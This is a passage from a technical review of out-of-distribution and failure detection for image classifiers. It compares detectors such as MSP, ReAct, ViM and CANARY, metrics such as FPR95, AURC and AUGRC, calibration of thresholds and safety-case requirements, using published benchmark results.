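The photographs contain enough detail for a model to learn to tell fur seals from sea lions. A transformer trained on all the categories of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

However, the transformer that accepted 98% of the fur seals had also been trained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on 1,000 classes. The final training removed "fur seal" from its labels, and the Mahalanobis detector did not use the model's features to separate fur seals from the remaining classes. An operator with access to the wider classifier might do better to keep all its labels and reject any image whose best label falls outside the classes of interest. This would catch fur seals but would help less with objects that are not on the list.

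Wider training helps with near outliers on average. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested seven architectures with and without ImageNet-21K. With it, MSP improved for all seven, and the share of NINCO images that the best available detector accepted fell by 9 to 30 percentage points. The table shows two of these pairs, along with models trained on other data. The last two columns give the average percentage of each NINCO class accepted.

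| Classifier | Extra training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | MSP | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 81.1 | 69.5 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B | Captioned images, as for CLIP | 86.6 | 61.9 | 49.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 47.2 | 40.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 86.8 | 63.2 | 55.7 |

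ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, and JFT-300M is a collection of about 300 million images. The kind of extra data evidently matters. The transformer was slightly more accurate with captioned images than with ImageNet-21K, but its best detector let through nearly twice as many outliers. JFT-300M improved EfficientNet's accuracy but made its best detector slightly worse. CLIP, when given class names instead of further training, accepted at least two thirds of the NINCO images. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear advantage for CLIP on near outliers, while a linear classifier on DINOv2 features beat an ordinarily trained transformer in all their detection tests.

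Earlier evidence that pretraining helps came from small images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) used a pretrained transformer to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was about 96%, according to *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022). One objection is that many CIFAR classes also occur in ImageNet-21K, so the supposed outliers were not new to the network.

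Later checks of this objection produced conflicting results. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that do not. Li and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, whose outliers all come from ImageNet-21K, jumped when pretraining included ImageNet-21K, while accuracy hardly changed. The gain on NINCO is therefore a better guide than the gain on ImageNet-OOD to how a pretrained model would handle something unfamiliar.

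### Whether better classifiers are better at rejecting

Vaze, Han and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2022) that classifiers that are more accurate on their known classes also tend to detect new classes better. If this held generally, an operator could choose the most accurate model and worry less about the detector.

Later tests only partly support the idea that more accurate classifiers detect outliers better. Li and colleagues compared 54 models with MSP as the detector. Accuracy and AUROC rose together among weak and middling models, but above roughly 75% accuracy the results on ImageNet-OOD scattered, and the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a roughly linear relation on NINCO when every model used MSP, but it disappeared when each model used its best detector. Zhang and colleagues expected two transformers with over 81% accuracy to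 detect outliers better than a ResNet-50 with 76%, but saw no noticeable improvement. They suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks better.

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether models that do well on standard tests also do well on harder ones. They generated near outliers with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. Two extra terms in its training kept the images close to ImageNet photographs in appearance while moving them away from the known classes. For the second term they used the disagreement within a group of classifiers:

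- Disagreement: H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. If one network assigns all its probability to "cat" and another assigns all of it to "dog", each prediction has zero entropy but their average has high entropy, so disagreement is high. If both assign 50% to each class, the two terms cancel and disagreement is zero. The resulting pictures contain patches of known objects in odd arrangements, which usually don't form anything recognisable.

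With entropy as the score, four vision transformers had AUROCs of 84.9% to 91.4% on ImageNet-O and 77.0% to 84.7% on the generated images, and they ranked in the same order on both. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that their test could replace the usual ones. The same finding suggests that a model that does better on the usual tests will also do better on harder outliers.

That reassurance is limited. The four transformers belong to one family and differ only in size and in how finely they divide the image. ImageNet-O is a difficult set and is not one of the four usual outlier sets. A jumble of object parts may also be a poor substitute for a complete, realistic animal such as a fur seal. Most importantly, the experiment ranks classifiers, whereas papers on detection mostly rank scores for a fixed classifier. The ranking of scores changed on the ResNet-50 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where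 ViM was more than seven points ahead of MSP on far outliers but nearly four points behind on near ones.

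## Which errors get through in use

The tests described so far measure how well a detector separates known classes from new ones. Most operators care more broadly about whether the label is wrong. An outlier always gets a wrong label, because the right one is not on the classifier's list. But classifiers also mislabel images of their own classes. A silent error, meaning a wrong prediction that the detector lets through, can do the same damage whatever its cause.

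In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of images it labels correctly. They argue that a detector should reject whatever lies outside this scope, a task better known as failure detection. The scope is specific to one network and changes when an operator retrains it, whereas whether an image counts as an outlier depends only on the training data and its classes. A network may correctly label a foggy photograph of a car even though its training data contained no fog, and it may mislabel an ordinary photograph of a cat. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise holds that a good detector rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the images come from.

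### Two detectors, compared by their errors

Suppose a system receives 1,000 images, of which 900 show known classes and 100 are outliers. The classifier mislabels 180 of the 900 known-class images. Two detectors each reject 45 known-class images, or 5%, the rate at which FPR95 is measured.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers accepted, of 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Misclassified images among the 45 rejections | 36 | 9 |
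| Misclassified images accepted, of 180 | 144 | 171 |
| Silent errors in total | 174 | 181 |
| Correct predictions accepted, of 720 | 711 | 684 |

B would rank far higher than A on the benchmark, with an FPR95 of 10% against 30%, but it lets through seven more errors and discards 27 more correct predictions. The classifier mislabeled four in five of the known-class images that A rejects, but only one in five of the 45 that B rejects. One in five is also the classifier's error rate across all the known-class images, so B catches no more of these errors than rejecting 45 of the images at random would. FPR95 doesn't reflect this difference because it takes into account how many known-class images a detector rejects, but not which ones.

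Which detector is safer depends on how common outliers are and how harmful each type of error is. B lets through fewer errors when the stream contains more than 135 outliers for every 900 known-class images, or about 13% of the total. If accepting an outlier is more than 1.35 times as harmful as mislabelling a known-class image, B is safer even in the original stream.

### The risk-coverage curve

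Research on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer, describes this trade-off with two quantities:

- Coverage: accepted images / all images
- Selective risk: accepted images with a wrong label / accepted images

Detector A has a coverage of 88.5% and a selective risk of 19.7% (174/885). Detector B has a coverage of 86.5% and a selective risk of 20.9%. Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk values, and the pairs for all thresholds form the risk-coverage curve. With a useful score, risk falls as the threshold rises, because the detector rejects mostly errors at first. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

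*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC for all research that aims to catch a classifier's errors. AUROC can also measure failure detection, as the probability that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one. But some detectors change how the classifier trains, and a detector that caused many new, easily caught errors could raise this AUROC while making the system worse. AURC avoids this problem by including the classifier's accuracy.

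One example is ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict whether a classifier is right. Its developers reported that it had a better failure AUROC than a baseline that averages the softmax outputs of many randomly thinned copies of the classifier. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the baseline had the better (lower) AURC, at 67.0 to ConfidNet's 72.7 (both multiplied by 1,000).

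AURC has faults of its own. Jaeger and colleagues found mistakes in two published programs for computing it, one of which put images with identical scores in random order. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed a more basic problem, which is that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. At low coverage the detector accepts so few images that a single error makes up much of the risk. If one of ten predictions is wrong and it has the highest score, AURC is 0.293. Moving it to second place lowers AURC to 0.193, while moving it from ninth place to last lowers AURC by only 0.011.

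Traub and colleagues therefore divide the accepted errors by all images instead of by accepted images. They call this the generalized risk, and its average over all levels of coverage the AUGRC. In the example with ten predictions, each step down the ranking now lowers the result by the same 0.01. With a for the classifier's accuracy and F for the failure AUROC, the metric has a simple formula:

- AUGRC = (1 − F) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

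For the ResNet-50 with 76.18% accuracy, a random score gives an AUGRC of 11.9% and a perfect score gives 2.8%. A score with a failure AUROC of 85% gives 5.6%. Starting from that score, one more point of AUROC lowers AUGRC by 0.18 points, while one more point of accuracy lowers it by 0.31. For this network, an operator could therefore gain more from a slightly better classifier than from a slightly better detector.

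The choice of metric affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking of errors got the better AURC, because the other method was highly confident in a few of its 446 mistakes. The images behind such confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can magnify the effect of errors in the test data.

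A related metric, e-AURC, subtracts the best AURC that any score could reach with the same classifier. This is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but Traub and colleagues point out that it does so only partly. These metrics usually count every mistake equally, although confusing two breeds of terrier may matter less than confusing a dog with a wolf. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that another measure of loss can replace the count of errors.

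### Softmax confidence across sources of failure

Jaeger and colleagues tested whether newer scores catch more errors than softmax confidence does. They trained classifiers on six datasets, ranging from house numbers to wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered four situations:

- ordinary test images
- new varieties of known classes, such as an unseen breed of a familiar animal
- 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths
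- new classes, some similar to the training classes and some very different

The scores came from research fields that rarely compare their methods with one another's. They included MSP, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance, entropy, averages over random copies of the network, and three scores that need special training. The table gives the AURC (times 1,000) for three of the scores on a vision transformer. The BREEDS dataset groups ImageNet images into 13 broad classes.

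| Training data | Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | Ordinary images | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS | New varieties of known classes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

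MSP performs best when the images show known classes, and one of the other scores performs best when many of them do not. The pattern was similar across the study, and no method beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of failures. The new-class tests even favoured outlier detectors, because Jaeger and colleagues left out misclassified known-class images to keep the focus on new classes. Outliers also made up more than half of the images in both CIFAR-100 rows, a share that few operators will see.

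The study did not include energy, ReAct, ASH or ViM, and it tested the Mahalanobis distance only on transformers. However, later studies that used more detectors and metrics other than AURC reached similar results, which supports the broad conclusion.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can worsen MSP's results. When a network's top probability is very close to 1, the computer can round it to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank the most confident predictions. On CIFAR-10, the failure AUROC of MSP on the transformer was 85.85% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.90% with 64-bit ones. Rounding barely affected convolutional networks. A reported gain over MSP on a transformer may therefore be partly due to rounding error. Storing logits as 64-bit numbers before applying softmax solves the problem.

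### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

Even perfect outlier detection would help less than one might expect. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the true outlier labels, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. They tested 54 scenarios, using three training datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), nine outlier sets for each, and two networks. Three of the nine outlier sets contained new classes. The other six contained images of known classes with changes such as blur, or with small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

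In most of the new-class scenarios, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, and every error it missed was a misclassified image of a known class. On altered images it missed more errors and discarded many correct predictions. In one example, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when the images were brightened by a factor of two. A detector that treated all these images as outliers would discard about four correct labels for each error it stopped.

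The 7% figure depends on the mix of test images, which contained far more outliers than most systems encounter. The earlier stream of 10,000 images had 100 outliers and about 2,360 mislabelled known-class images. A perfect outlier detector would miss all of the mislabelled known-class images, which make up 96% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether they counted outliers or errors. Counting errors did not hurt every newer method, since ReAct's advantage over the plain scores was clearest on that measure. This conflicts with ReAct's poor results elsewhere. However, they set each detector's threshold to the value that worked best on the test, which an operator cannot do.

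One detector draws a box around the features of each class's training images. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Why maximum logit loses to softmax on ImageNet

The 2023 *ImageNet-OOD* study applied both standards to the same scores. The maximum logit was slightly better than MSP at finding the study's new classes. MSP was better at rejecting outliers and misclassified images together, with an AUROC of 86.9% compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit. The table gives this failure AUROC for several scores, averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

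| Score | ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet with OpenImage-O | ImageNet-C with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 90.0 | 80.8 |
| Max-cosine | 84.8 | 88.5 | 73.5 |
| Maximum logit | 84.1 | 89.2 | 76.9 |
| Energy | 83.1 | 88.5 | 75.5 |
| ViM | 82.5 | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| ASH-B | 81.0 | 88.3 | 67.7 |

MSP ranks first in every column. ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points at finding new classes in OpenImage-O, but trails it by 1.7 points when misclassified ImageNet photographs also count as errors, and by 13 points on corrupted images.

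The reversal comes from the misclassified known-class images. The maximum logit and MSP rank the outliers almost identically, and MSP ranks correct predictions slightly higher, but the maximum logit ranks ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets wrong clearly higher than MSP does. This counts as an improvement in a new-class test, because those photographs do show known classes, but it makes errors harder for an operator to stop.

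For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it logits of 10 and 9.9 for those two classes and 1 for a third, and pick the wrong label. The maximum logit is 10, a high score that suggests a familiar image, but the MSP is only 0.52 because the two classes are nearly tied. An outlier with logits of 5, 2 and 1 has an MSP of 0.94. The maximum logit therefore ranks the photograph above the outlier, as a new-class test requires, while MSP ranks it below. A correctly labelled image with logits of 7, 2 and 1 has an MSP of 0.99, so MSP ranks it above both errors, whereas the maximum logit ranks it below the mislabelled photograph.

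### When finding new classes is the goal

Some operators specifically want to detect new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* mentions systems that keep learning and need to detect unfamiliar categories in order to collect training data for them. Similarly, a biologist looking for species missing from a survey's list doesn't benefit from reviewing blurry photos of deer, which are already on the list. The usual AUROC is the right measure for this use, and the detector should accept a deer photo even if the classifier mislabels it. Papers that promise fewer failures, rather than the discovery of new classes, need a different test.

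Errors on outliers may also deserve extra weight because they can be worse. A classifier that confuses two kinds of truck is still roughly right, while one that labels an unfamiliar obstacle as a plastic bag may not be. This is a good reason to count the two kinds of error separately and weight them by harm, but FPR95 in effect gives no weight to misclassified in-distribution images.

### Combining two scores

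If one score is better at finding outliers and another at finding misclassified images, an operator can use both. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) proposed a score called SIRC that combines softmax confidence, which helps catch misclassifications, with feature information that helps catch outliers, such as the length of the feature vector or of ViM's residual.

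Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, set a separate threshold for each of the two scores, and the system accepts an image only if it passes both. They evaluate the system by its F1 score, which combines precision, the share of accepted images with a correct label, and recall, the share of known-class images that the system accepts and labels correctly. In the worked example, F1 is 79.7% for detector A and 77.5% for detector B, which is the same order as a ranking by silent errors.

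In tests on the OpenOOD benchmark, adding an outlier score to MSP helped clearly with far outliers but only marginally with near ones. Li, Sha and colleagues report the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds. This favors using two thresholds, because they can always match the result of one if the other is set so low that it rejects nothing. An operator has to choose both without seeing the future outliers, and may do worse.

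Another example compares two CIFAR-100 classifiers, one trained in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. The CutMix classifier was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but its confidence was a worse indicator of its own mistakes. Overall, the ordinarily trained classifier was more reliable, even though the CutMix classifier ranks higher on outlier AUROC alone.

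The most recent test, from October 2026, covers mistakes on known classes when the appearance of images changes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that MSP reduces a feature vector to one number. On a transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 of the 768 possible directions leave MSP almost unchanged, so the features might hold information that MSP misses. They found that most of what feature-based detectors measure duplicates MSP. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes improved the feature score's AUROC by 5.6 points, but improved the AUROC of the feature score combined with MSP by only about 0.2 points.

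Their detector, CANARY, keeps the part that does add something:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most.
2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the image to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, using only training images that the classifier labels correctly.
3. It converts this distance and MSP to percentiles, and adds their logarithms with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

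CANARY matched or beat MSP on e-AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition, and lost by tiny margins in the other three. Its gains were often small too. For two transformers with the same architecture, it added 0.42 points of AUROC for the one with the weaker MSP and 0.08 for the other. The 385 combinations work out to 77 conditions for each of five networks, so most of the conditions are probably the 75 standard image corruptions, but the largest gains came on natural changes such as unusual viewpoints. An operator can add CANARY at little risk and does not need outliers to tune it.

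### False alarms when outliers are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many outliers as known-class images. Suppose a deployed system processes 100,000 images, of which only 100 are outliers. A detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of the outliers, and one with an FPR95 of 10% catches 90. Both also reject 5% of the known-class images, or 4,995. A reviewer who checks the rejected images sees about 72 for each outlier with the weaker detector and about 57 with the better one. At ten seconds per image, the review takes about 14 hours either way.

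However, some of these false alarms are useful. If the classifier is 80% accurate and the detector behaves like A in the earlier example, the classifier has mislabeled four in five of the known-class images the detector rejects. The reviewer then corrects 3,996 mistakes and finds 70 outliers. With a detector like B, the reviewer finds 90 outliers but corrects only 999 mistakes.

An operator with less time for review could raise the acceptance rate for known-class images from 95% to 99.5%, which would cut false alarms to about 500. FPR95 does not show how many outliers the detector would catch at 99.5%, so the operator needs results measured at a threshold that flags only as many images as the reviewers can check.

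### Thresholds that drift

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, call the threshold a safety-critical design choice. They criticise letting it vary between outlier sets. Treating outliers as the positive class and fixing the share that the detector must catch causes this, because each set then needs its own threshold. A deployed system uses one threshold for all inputs. They recommend setting it with known-class images or with outliers not used in the final test.

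Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a metric, AUTC, that measures how much the choice of threshold matters. It is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the rate of missed outliers and the rate of false alarms at every threshold between 0 and 1. Two detectors with a perfect AUROC can have very different AUTCs. If one gives nearly all outliers a score near one end of the scale and nearly all known-class images a score near the other, almost any threshold works. If the other detector's scores for the two groups meet in the middle, a small mistake in the threshold can cause many errors. The weakness of AUTC, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge, is that rescaling the scores changes it, even though rescaling does not affect which images a detector can separate.

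A carefully chosen threshold can become wrong after deployment. Suppose the scores of known-class images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold rejects the lowest 5%. If fog lowers every score by 1, the threshold rejects 26% of known-class images, and if fog lowers every score by 2, it rejects 64%. Real scores also fall when images are corrupted. In the *ImageNet-OOD* tests, MSP separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from new classes with an AUROC of 79.8%, but the AUROC was only 55.5% when corrupted ImageNet images replaced the ordinary ones.

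Drift can also go unnoticed. If a new camera makes the classifier less accurate but doesn't change the scores, the rejection rate stays the same while the share of wrong labels among accepted images rises. To detect this, an operator has to label a sample of accepted images from time to time and measure the error rate directly.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Conformal methods set a threshold on a detector's scores that mathematically guarantees a limit on false alarms, for any detector and any network. To limit false alarms to 5%, an operator collects 999 known-class images not used in training, sorts their scores, and uses the 50th lowest as the threshold. A new known-class image is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so the probability that it lands below the threshold is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

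The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed outliers, so even a detector that gives every image a random score satisfies it. The 5% is an average over possible calibration samples and over all classes, so some classes may have many more false alarms. Most importantly, the new images must come from the same source as the 999 calibration images. After a change of weather or camera, a new image is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the guarantee no longer holds.

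Other conformal methods return a list of labels that contains the correct one with a set probability, such as 95%. The correct label for an outlier is not among the classifier's labels, so no list can contain it.

A different kind of guarantee limits errors directly. Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm that uses validation images to find the threshold with the highest coverage while keeping the selective risk below a chosen limit with high probability. With a limit of 15% on CIFAR-100, the guarantee held on ordinary test images, but the risk exceeded the limit as the images became more corrupted. Requiring a higher probability kept the risk below the limit under stronger corruption, because it left a larger margin. An operator could use such a test to estimate the margin needed for expected conditions, but not for unforeseen changes.

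### What safety assurance requires

In safety engineering, a detector's score is one piece of evidence in a larger argument. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers build a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Developers start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They derive requirements from the hazards in that domain, first for the whole system and then for each component.

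Hodge and colleagues want the detector's requirements to be measurable, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of a general aim like robustness. FPR95 has the same form, but its 95% is a convention. The figures in a safety case have to come from what happens when the detector fails, and they have to be tested on images from the intended domain.

A traffic-sign classifier for European cars can face three situations that a benchmark can easily mix up. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn a third sign that appears often enough in the training data. A new-class detector is designed for the Chinese sign. The other two signs belong to known classes, so a new-class test would count rejecting them as a mistake, even though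 misclassifying either could cause an accident.

Whether an error gets through also depends on how independent the detector is from the classifier. Most detectors in the ImageNet rankings use the classifier's own logits or features. Hodge and colleagues note that this is efficient but ties the detector's performance closely to the classifier's. If the network represents a fur seal as a sea lion, a detector built on the same features has that mistake in its input. A separate model can provide a more independent check, but it requires more computation and is another component to verify.

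The safety case must also cover what happens after an alarm. Developers have to specify the immediate response, such as a safe fallback or a call to a human, and then how to assess the cause and correct it. They also have to keep checking whether the original assumptions hold, since a system may end up in places or weather that its designers did not anticipate. AUROC measures none of this, and a good detector can still fail in use if its alarm arrives too late for the driver to react.

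According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between monitoring a running system's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. Established methods exist for monitoring the input and output. For the internal representation, the paper proposes checking whether the network's features include the ones it needs for the landing task, and discarding the prediction if they do not. An image can look normal and yield a confident answer while those features are missing, so checks on the input and output alone could let the prediction through.

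Other work on automated landing evaluates monitors by the model errors they predict. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) cites the results of Guérin and colleagues and describes outlier detection as, at best, a rough proxy for a model's actual errors. Developers can still use outlier detectors under this approach, but they have to show how many wrong predictions the detectors stop.

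## Whether rankings hold for other classifiers and label sets

Most of the rankings so far come from a ResNet-50 with standard training and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An operator who picks the top-ranked detector will often run it on a network that uses a newer training method, a different set of classes, or both.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training

Gerhard Krumpl, Henning Avenhaus and Horst Possegger designed *One Model, Many Behaviors* to isolate the effect of training. The study uses 56 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet. One uses the original training recipe, and 15 use adversarial training, which feeds a network images altered to fool it. Most of the others use image distortions, pretraining that teaches the network to give related images similar features, or newer recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy.

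They ran 21 detectors on each network, with near and far outliers from OpenOOD v1.5, two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and a set of synthetic images. The table gives each network's accuracy and its AUROC averaged over all detectors and outlier sets, in percent. MixUp trains on blends of two photographs and their labels. A1, A1h and TorchVision 2 are training recipes that combine several techniques.

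| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Original recipe | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

Among networks no more accurate than the one trained with the original recipe, those with higher accuracy also tended to detect outliers better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks the correlation was −0.08, and across all networks it was 0.04. The less accurate networks are mostly adversarially trained, so the positive correlation may reflect the harm from that training more than any benefit of accuracy. The negative correlation is too weak to justify avoiding accurate networks. How a network was trained evidently matters more than its accuracy, since AugMix improved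 both accuracy and detection, and A1 and A1h differ by nine points of AUROC at almost the same accuracy.

### Why ReAct stops working

Performance fell more for some detectors than for others. Krumpl and colleagues compared the maximum logit with ReAct, which caps high activations, on four of the networks. The table gives FPR95 on iNaturalist. Their software follows OpenOOD in treating outliers as the positive class, so these values are not comparable with the four-set results for ResNet-50.

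| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

When the TorchVision 2 training recipe replaces the original, ReAct goes from 14 points better than the maximum logit to 11 points worse, even though iNaturalist is one of the easiest outlier sets. ReAct caps high activations, which works in ordinarily trained networks because outliers drive a few activations unusually high. TorchVision 2 uses MixUp and CutMix, which make the feature vectors shorter and less varied, along with other techniques. It leaves over a hundred times as many activations near zero as the original recipe does. The pattern fades as a result, and a cap no longer separates outliers from normal inputs. Outdated settings probably don't explain the drop, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors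 instead of using the published settings.

They also found that the type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector by itself for only 7%. When they excluded the near outliers, on which most detectors perform poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

### Which detectors stay reliable

SCALE, which leads the four-set comparison on the original ResNet-50, also had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21. But its results varied widely between networks, so its average rank may not predict how well it works on the one an operator deploys.

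GRAM, a detector from 2020, came second with an average rank of 6.54, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the top-ranked detector. It compares statistics from several layers of the network with those of the training images. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than with the original recipe. The average drop was 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. Neither detector depends much on the absolute size of the activations. Krumpl and colleagues advise operators of heavily customised networks to prefer detectors of this kind or run their own tests.

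However, GRAM did no better than chance at separating the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones on ImageNet photographs. Its AUROC was 50.0%, compared with 63.2% for nearest neighbours and 84.8% for MSP. An operator who chose GRAM for its stability would still need a second score, such as MSP, to catch misclassified images of known classes.

A smaller check with four vision transformers gave similar results. Detectors that alter activations got much worse and those based on distances or feature statistics held up fairly well, but four networks are too few to rank the detectors.

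### Choosing a detector from the features

If the right detector depends on the network, an operator would like to choose a detector without collecting outliers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) asked whether measurements of a trained network can predict which detectors suit it. They trained vision transformers and a small convolutional network (VGG-13) on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and two versions of CIFAR-100, using three training methods.

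The study sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features, so the same set can change groups when the training data changes. Images of house numbers, for example, are in the middle group for CIFAR classifiers and the far group for Tiny ImageNet. The study ranked detectors by AURC and AUGRC, which measure how many wrong predictions are accepted, and reported groups of statistically indistinguishable top detectors instead of single winners.

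Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at catching misclassified known-class images on both kinds of network. For new classes, the leaders depended on the network:

- On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best with near outliers. Detectors that use the geometry of the features, such as fDBD, became more competitive as the outliers got further away.
- On fine-tuned transformers, the leaders were mainly detectors that measure how much of an image's features the main directions of the training data fail to capture, as ViM does.

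Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean. Detectors that use class means or class boundaries did better when this process was advanced, while detectors that use gradients or the overall shape of the training data did better when it was not. Across the training methods, the correlation between the geometry of the features and the detector rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70.

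They then built a predictor that takes eight measurements of collapse and returns a shortlist of detectors. After training it on VGG-13 networks, they applied it unchanged to ResNet-18. They report regret, the AUGRC of the best detector on the shortlist minus that of the best detector overall. Average regret was 55% to 80% lower than with the strongest single detector used everywhere.

This comparison favours the shortlist, because finding the best detector on the list requires a test with outliers, and a longer list can only lower the regret. VGG-13 and ResNet-18 are also both convolutional networks trained on small images. The predictor is therefore more useful for ruling detectors out than for picking one. Its measurements need only the training data, so trying it takes little effort.

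### Seventeen label sets on one model

With a vision-language model, an operator can change the classes by typing a new list of names. To test whether detector rankings hold after such a change, de la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 label sets, including ImageNet, birds, satellite images, drawings and digits, in a July 2026 audit. The table below shows some of their results as FPR95 in percent. GL-MCM adds the matches of individual image patches to MCM. The last two rows leave out a texture dataset that shares images with its own outliers.

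| Label set | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Sketches | 88 | 97 | 99 | 88 | 83 | 56 | 42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
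| Average of 16 | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

Every detector exceeds 80% on at least one label set. Mahalanobis accepts almost no outliers on satellite images and digits but accepts nearly all of them on ImageNet.

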